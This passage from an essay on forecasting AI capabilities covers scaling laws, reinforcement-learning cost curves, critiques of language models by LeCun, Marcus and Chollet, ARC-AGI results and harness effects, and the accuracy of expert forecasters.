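C is training computation, c is the loss that no amount of training removes, and b is negative. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted some coding results, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The test was HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI let the small models try each problem many times and recorded how often they passed. It then averaged the logarithms of the pass rates instead of the rates themselves. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and one that solves it once in 100 both look like failures on a normal test, but on a logarithmic scale the second is clearly ahead. The average followed this curve:

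−(average log of the pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose the left side is 6 for one model and 4 for another with a thousand times the computation, corresponding to typical pass rates of 0.25 and 1.8 per cent. Each thousandfold increase then divides the figure by 1.5, so the next one should bring it to 2.7, a pass rate of about 7 per cent. A forecaster can predict this while both models' pass rates are still below 2 per cent.

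OpenAI registered these forecasts before training ended, which makes them much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But it left out the 15 hardest problems because the small models solved them too rarely to give a usable pass rate. Those problems would matter most to people who want to know which new abilities a model will have. OpenAI divided the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty and published the chart for one. It reported that the forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

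The GPT-4 Technical Report gives one example of a trend that reversed. Earlier models had done worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did far better than any of the earlier models.

Outsiders had more difficulty predicting GPT-4's performance because OpenAI didn't publish the model's size or training computation. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* reviews its author's earlier forecast, based on an estimate of the model's loss, that GPT-4 would score 79.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The previous record was 75.2 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4, so the forecast predicted just over a third of the improvement. Some of the error may have come from guessing the unpublished inputs, and some from converting a loss into a test score.

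### From loss to ability

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then suddenly succeed. If abilities usually arrive this way, experiments on small models can't predict them.

A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric often creates the jump, as all-or-nothing scoring does in the 20-step job. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate a steadier measure, such as the success rate per step, and convert the result back to the original metric. But the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets 85 per cent of digits right instead of a predicted 90, it scores 44 per cent on whole answers instead of 59. Changing the metric also doesn't always help. *Scaling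 Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later research on abilities that stayed "stubbornly emergent".

Researchers tried other ways around the problem in 2024. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues replaced computation with hidden ability scores that they inferred from the models' results, an idea close to the ECI. Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed giving small models extra training on the task itself, called fine-tuning, so that the ability appears at a smaller size.

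More recent work has mostly tested how far such forecasts can be trusted. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tasks for models trained with more than 20 times the computation of the models used to fit the trend. Lourie and colleagues later examined 46 tasks from the same study individually. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

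These results are compatible, because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average. This gives some reason to trust a forecast of a broad index such as the ECI more than a forecast of one particular skill, though people often need to know about the particular skill. Small changes in the experiment also matter. Lourie and colleagues found that scores on one test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another that gave the models a different number of answer choices. However, the models were small, and Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

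The reliability of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) ran a backtest that used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, a shorter range than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast. If the largest training runs keep growing at Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold a year, a factor of 100 corresponds to about three and a half years and a factor of 1,000 to about five and a half. Someone with today's largest models could therefore forecast a few years ahead in principle, provided that developers kept using the same method throughout.

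Instead of looking for the right formula, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to continue the accuracy curves of other models. The network uses those models' scores so far and their losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped scaling law. This method is trend extrapolation with technical evidence as one of its inputs, and it doesn't explain why a given curve bends.

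In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the most promising attempt to forecast abilities that small models lack. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores of zero, so they made the test easier by degrees. For example, they showed the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden, and varied how many it could see. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one series of models scored close to zero until training compute reached 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, even a model trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 per cent.

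Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and help had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their formula is:

score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training computation and H is the share of the solution that the model can see. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, seeing a quarter of the solution has the same effect as using ten times the computation. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the large model's value. Their best version, fitted only to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, predicted a score within 3 points of the 25.9 per cent achieved by a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

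These tests used models whose results were already available, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's registered forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues also left out of their main comparison any family in which the largest model scored zero, because they considered the prediction trivial, but a forecaster would not know that score in advance. A company that wants to know whether its next model will be able to do something dangerous needs to know how often the method predicts an ability that then fails to appear. Their hints also require a worked solution or a stronger model that can help, and neither exists for a problem that nobody has solved.

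### Curves that flatten under reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but reasoning models owe much of their ability to post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. Yet GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher on the ECI. A forecaster who knew only how much compute each model had used would have ranked them in the wrong order, even with a good scaling law.

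The largest public study of how reinforcement learning scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on it. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) They fitted this curve to the share of problems that a model solves during training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning so far, and C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at 30 per cent with a ceiling of 65, a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. It would reach 58 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 63 after 20,000 and 64.5 after 40,000. The last doubling uses as much computation as all the training before it and adds less than two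 points.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the extended curve closely matched the second half of the run. The estimated ceiling was 64.5 per cent, and the actual results levelled off at about 65. The kind of formula that works for pretraining loss did badly on the same data. It gave a ceiling of 100 per cent, which fell to 74 when they dropped some of the earliest points.

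Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a run to predict only the second half of the same run, on problems of the same kind as those in the training set. They did not predict a larger model's ceiling from a smaller one's. When they trained a much larger model, its ceiling was far higher, and it overtook the small model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

The ceiling also depended on details that have little to do with reinforcement learning. The software that wrote the answers and the software that learned from them rounded numbers slightly differently. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, so the first figure was not the limit of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, which makes their curves very useful for choosing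 between methods. The curves are less useful for predicting what the field will achieve after it has changed methods several times.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the ceiling can't be identified reliably until a run levels off, the same difficulty that Ge and colleagues had with METR's time horizons. But for a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss strongly predicted its score afterwards, better than it predicted the score just before reinforcement learning began. If this result holds for the largest models, pretraining loss, which scaling laws forecast well, is more informative about reasoning ability than the results of Lourie and colleagues suggest.

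Forecasting what a model learns beyond its training problems is much harder. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models from different companies, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The reliability of predictions from the researchers' scaling curves also varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

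They also compared how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The second measure can reveal rare abilities, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has about a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. After training, the models often did better in one attempt but worse in 1,024, because they relied on fewer strategies. But on BoxNet, a planning task, Qwen improved on both measures, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent in one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent in 1,024. So a higher score in one attempt, as in ordinary use, doesn't show whether a model can solve a wider range of problems than before.

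### When will data, chips and money run short?

Technical evidence can also support a forecast that progress will slow, if it shows that a method needs more of something than anyone can supply. Data is the simplest case, because the Chinchilla formula includes it. If a developer could never get more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss could not fall below 1.892, however large the model. Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data, which takes a hundred times the computation, would give a slightly lower loss of 1.886.

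To keep the best ratio while computation grows 3.6-fold a year, developers need 1.9 times as much text every year, and good text will eventually run short. That wouldn't necessarily end progress. The formula treats every token alike, but developers can look for better text, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts to learn from. Forecasters can use the constraint to estimate when one route will become harder, but they still have to judge how good the alternatives are.

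In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning is about to become an expensive way to improve models. His evidence is mainly two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, over about a hundredfold increase in computation. With more computation for inference, which lets the finished model think for longer, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. With more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second line is roughly half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the computation. He found a similar slope for o3, whose score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

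The figure of 10,000 is rounded up generously. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,300, and the o3 figures imply about 7,400. The difference hardly affects the argument, since all three numbers are far above 100.

Companies nevertheless got large gains from reinforcement learning while adding little to their total training computation, because they started with very little reinforcement learning. The next table follows Ord's reasoning, with pretraining computation set to 1.

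| Reinforcement learning | Total training computation | Cost of the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | Total rises 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | Total rises 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | Total rises 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | Total rises 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that each of these steps improves a model about as much as letting it think three times as long. The early steps take little extra compute, but the later ones take nearly ten times as much as everything before. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind. He expected one or two more jumps from scaling reinforcement learning 10 or 100 times further, after which gains would no longer be available for little extra compute.

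Going beyond that would soon run into physical limits. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, which xAI trained in a data centre with 200,000 chips, this would require a million data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity. This estimate is much less certain than the slope, because it multiplies several rough conversion rates together.

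That leaves longer thinking as the main way to get better results from more computation, and a company pays for it every time somebody uses the model. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising, since a benchmark that ignores cost may not show the problem. Rapid progress during 2026 is therefore not evidence against his forecast.

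Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the hardest tasks often require long and expensive thinking at first, but its main objection is that the cost soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

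Epoch AI also doubts Ord's slope, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and there are few data points. Better methods can change the slope a great deal. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total cost, so the early curves may understate what a careful developer can do.

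Both objections have some force, but the one about price contradicts Ord less directly than it seems to, because he is concerned with the cost of reaching a new level of ability, while Epoch AI measures how quickly an existing level gets cheaper. If a new ability first requires a hundredfold increase in spending on inference, Epoch AI's rates imply that it will be available at the original price two to three years later. Forecasters can largely ignore that delay when predicting the first demonstration, if someone is willing to pay for it, but they have to add it when predicting when ordinary firms will use the ability. Epoch AI also concedes that the price trend might slow, and that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere.

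The best way to decide between Epoch AI's view and Ord's would be to measure how much the top score for a fixed amount of money rises each year from 2027. Ord's charts imply that ten times more inference adds about 30 points in the middle of a benchmark's range. If costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, the best score available for $10 per task should rise by 21 to 30 points a year. If the only savings came from cheaper chips, with prices halving every 2.5 years as Cotra assumed, it would rise by about four. A rise near 30 points would favour Epoch AI, while a rise near four would favour Ord if models with unlimited budgets kept setting records. The test would need tasks that developers hadn't trained their models on, because otherwise the fall in cost might be the benchmark effect that Epoch AI warns about. METR's expenditure horizon also accounts for cost and is close to the measure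 needed, but so far it covers only one contest.

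## How reliable are arguments that a method cannot reach a capability?

Ord thinks that further progress with today's methods will become very expensive. Some critics of language models argue that the method lacks something essential, so no amount of money would bring it to human-level ability. Most of them expect human-level AI to arrive eventually by another route. Their arguments therefore apply to AI progress only while developers keep using the present method.

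### Compounding errors

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. LeCun calls e the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is correct with this probability:

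p = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1 per cent. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can lower the error rate but says it can't remove the problem. He would abandon token-by-token generation. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains the appeal of one alternative, a model that gives a single score to a whole answer, so there is no chain along which errors can build up. But turning those scores into probabilities requires adding them up over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute.

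The algebra is correct (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*), but the conclusion assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption about correction matters more. If a model makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90 per cent of the time instead of about 37 per cent.

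Even without any correction, the formula has a more hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, kept both of LeCun's assumptions and solved for the length of chain, H, that a model completes with probability s when it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with a 1 per cent error rate per step completes a chain of about 69 steps half the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 per cent lengthens that chain to about 693 steps.

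Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave like the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without reasoning, even the best model in the main experiment fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each turn dropped as the task went on.

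To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model saw in its own record, the more new ones it made, and this was also true of larger models. LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models, because each mistake made the next one more likely. Models trained to reason didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

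Reasoning also helped with long sums in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps, but R1, its reasoning version, could do over 100. At a success rate of 80 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini would make one in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long jobs. Still, the experiment shows that a change in training removed a weakness that making models larger had not.

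Mathematical proofs are a harder test, since one false step invalidates the whole proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes proofs of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, which OpenAI and Anthropic published independently in November. Both came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and three separate checking programs accepted Anthropic's. Root.cz found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. A system that can check its steps and try again doesn't face the exponential build-up of errors in LeCun's argument. His argument is stronger for work such as business strategy, where a wrong step may go unnoticed for years.

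### Understanding the physical world

LeCun's second argument, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that language models don't understand physical reality. He made it in a debate reported by The Decoder, while granting that the models have superhuman knowledge in text form. His opponent, the physicist Adam Brown, compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produced complex minds. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun prefers an architecture called JEPA, which learns to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. He still held his view in September 2026, when Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

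Robot tests offer one way to check the claim. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. These results seem to support LeCun, at least on handling objects, but some of what looks like poor understanding of the world may be due to poor controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts out of ten to all ten, with no change to the model.

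### Reliability and learning on the job

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks work well when a rough answer is enough but can't be trusted when a rare mistake could have serious consequences. Because they learn from examples, they tend to fail on unusual cases, which are common in the real world. He proposed combining them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, he disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

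The 2022 title was wrong as a forecast of stalled progress, but it has held up better as a description of a weakness. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks between March and October 2026, while their 80 per cent horizon barely moved. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the robot test, also measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this rate fell from 92 per cent to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, a large improvement but still a poor result.

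Some evidence also supports the remedy. Case and Danger built a purely symbolic program for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and described it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Alone, the program solved 13 per cent of the public tasks. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, it scored 32 per cent on the contest leaderboard, though the task sets differ. Language models have also started to write their own symbolic programs. When researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it wrote maze solvers and planners for each new game. Marcus can fairly say that symbols turned out to be useful, but getting them did not require replacing the neural network.

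Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasise a different gap, that models don't learn from being used. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel wrote that employees become valuable over months, as they absorb context and learn from their failures, whereas a model starts every session at the same level. He argued that better instructions can't fully make up for this, just as notes from one pupil's failed attempt couldn't teach the next pupil to play the saxophone. Karpathy told him in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly for this reason.

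As a partial substitute, developers can have the model keep notes or summarise its earlier work. Patel doubted that such summaries would work as well in other jobs as in programming, where most of what matters is already text. In the robot test, models got five practice runs and could save instructions, but they still couldn't do the laundry. Five runs are far less practice than six months in a job, though, and no public test yet covers a period that long. Patel gave even odds that an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

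### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, did the most to make his claim measurable. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high score on a familiar task shows little about intelligence, since a developer can achieve one with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and thought deep learning was weak at this because it mostly reuses patterns from its training. His test consists of small puzzles on coloured grids, each with a different hidden rule. The solver sees a few examples of the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

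The table gives the early and latest scores for each version. The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions.

| Test | Early scores | Latest scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 0% for ordinary language models, single digits for reasoning models | 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
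| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.37% for the best model | 81.2% with the standard software, 100% with the developer's |

AnotherWrapper (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as the ARC-AGI-1 record holder. The other recent scores come from the 4 December results that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

For five years, results on the first test supported Chollet's argument. Developers increased training computation enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the score rose only from 0 to about 5 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with far more computation. Chollet had been right about the method in use when he wrote, but anyone who took his argument as a forecast of what AI would do by the mid-2020s was wrong, because developers changed the method.

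Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within months of a diagnosis of why models failed at it. In May 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined 160 attempts by two leading models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the Foundation's explanation of why both scored below 1 per cent. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, remarked that extending the line from GPT-5.5's 0.43 per cent three months earlier would put scores near the maximum by the end of the year. Extending the two scores along an S-curve, with the log-odds rising at a constant rate, gives 62 per cent in October and 97 per cent in January. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September, and the best comparable score in December was 81.2 per cent. This calculation uses only two points and was made after the fact, but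 it was closer to the later scores than a forecast based on the diagnosed errors would have been.

The foundation itself was also wrong to expect that AI systems would keep needing more moves than people to work out a game, even once they could finish it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

ARC Prize warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, and it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Choosing tasks that current models fail is a reasonable way to study what remains difficult, but it means that every new version will start near zero however fast AI is improving. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing from a low opening score about how long the test will last.

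### Did the model or its software earn the score?

The table's two figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had limited the performance of OpenAI's model. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it discarded the oldest part of the game record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

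ARC Prize had used a plain harness to measure the model's intelligence rather than the engineers' ingenuity. Its concern was reasonable, because in a test with Duke University, described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built it a special harness and zero on an unfamiliar one. But OpenAI's settings were not built for the games, and any customer can switch them on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such general settings as fair, provided the settings and the cost were clear.

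When Astra appeared, ARC Prize therefore tested it with both harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's harness and Astra's reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7 per cent, so memory made far more difference than extra thinking. The Next Web points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7, although many reports compared the 7.8 with Astra's 99.9.

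Which score to use depends on the question. The higher score is better for forecasting what customers can do with a model, because customers get the memory as well. The standard harness is better for comparing models, or for finding out how much a model can do with only its own notes. But it is a strange test of learning, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. Either score counts against the view that language models were far from handling unfamiliar games, since even on the standard harness the best score rose from 0.37 to 81.2 per cent in about nine months.

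### Judging the future by present weaknesses

Erdil argues that people have repeatedly made the mistake of imagining a better version of the kind of AI that exists when they write and treating everything else as out of reach. When neural networks trained on labelled examples dominated the field, economists described AI as a "prediction machine". A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, listing what AI could and couldn't do, left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, which were among AI's most important abilities nine years later.

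Erdil sees the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add about 0.7 per cent to output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can help with 20 per cent of tasks, and automation is profitable for 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Costs on these fall by 15 per cent, so their productivity rises by 17.6 per cent, and the total gain is 0.8 per cent. Each step may be reasonable for today's language models with some improvements, but the calculation keeps the 20 per cent fixed for a decade, even though it is a judgement about what language models could do around 2023.

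Erdil's alternative, reasoning from the human brain, also gives a number. He estimates that developers already have as much computation and data as a brain uses, and lack only an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take more computation in total than the field has already used (10^26 to 10^30 FLOP) but no more than 10^45 FLOP, an upper limit based on evolution. He treats each tenfold step in between as equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 steps, which implies a 16 to 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this for possible errors in the model and gets 10 per cent, before allowing for ways in which engineers might do better than evolution. The estimate depends on the assumption that all steps are equally likely, for which he has no evidence.

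His ranking of tasks has held up better. Evolution refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years but had very little time to work on abstract reasoning, so in March 2025 he expected science to be easier to automate than its prestige suggests, and physical work to be harder. Twenty months later, AI systems were proving old conjectures but were failing to load a dishwasher. The forecast was not especially bold, since models were already improving fast at mathematics when he wrote.

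Erdil chose his examples to make a point and left out sceptics who were right. In the 1960s, for example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs made of explicit rules wouldn't achieve common sense, and decades of work on such programs did not prove him wrong.

### Technical foresight that succeeded

Knowledge of a method has also led people to predict capabilities that others thought it could not reach. In 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared, the writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that simple neural networks would keep gaining new abilities as developers gave them more data and computation, without a separate idea for each one. His evidence was that the models' loss was still falling smoothly and that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples much better than smaller models could. Many researchers disagreed at the time. Most later developments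 support his view, although reasoning training combined a new idea with more data and computation.

Kokotajlo made more specific claims in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a year-by-year story starting in 2022. He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. He predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to outside estimates for the largest models of the time. For 2025 he described developers taking a large pretrained model and using reinforcement learning to make it act as an agent, which is roughly what they did. He reached these forecasts by extending trends in computation and thinking through what people would do with the resulting models, so the forecasts draw on both kinds of evidence.

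He also made mistakes. He expected AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at a strong human level in 2022. In his story, AI propaganda and censorship had split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, but nothing so drastic has happened.

People still cite the essay because so much of it came true, so its success is weak evidence of how reliable such forecasts are. If 200 people each publish a detailed scenario and each has a 2 per cent chance of looking prescient by luck, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. The failures get less attention. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the foremost experts on neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. A fair test of technical foresight would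 collect such forecasts before anyone knew the results and score all of them.

### What makes such an argument useful

A forecaster can use a claim about a method's limits if it names a measurable task and a date before which the method won't do it. Patel's forecasts about taxes and learning on the job meet this standard. LeCun's claim that language models are doomed does not meet it, because no result by any particular year would count against the claim. Chollet supplied measurable tests but no dates.

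The forecaster also needs a reason to think that developers won't change the method. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof is still valid, but networks with more layers can do it, and by the late 1980s researchers were training them routinely.

Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that today's method won't reach some ability by 2030, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that developers will find a change to the method that does. The chance that AI has the ability by 2030 is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. An argument that made the forecaster 99 per cent sure of the limit would lower this only to about 50 per cent. If the forecaster stayed 90 per cent sure but put the chance of a successful change at 10 per cent, the chance of AI having the ability would fall to 19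 per cent.

A critic who wants to affect the forecast should focus less on proving that the present method falls short and more on showing why a replacement is unlikely in time. A shortage of data, chips or electricity can be a good reason if it would also affect the alternatives. A long record of failed attempts to fix the weakness is another. It is much harder to argue that nobody will try, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and their researchers can use published weaknesses to decide what to work on.

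## Do experts and skilled forecasters beat a simple trend line?

Forecasting tournaments avoid the selection problem of famous predictions, because the organisers score everyone who took part. They can also score a simple mechanical rule as a baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". If someone who knows a lot about AI can't beat a rule like that, their knowledge isn't helping them forecast.

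### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Over four months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, and they could earn rewards for arguments that made others more accurate. They made their final changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

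The organisers now have answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple choice) | 25% | 7.2% |
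| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

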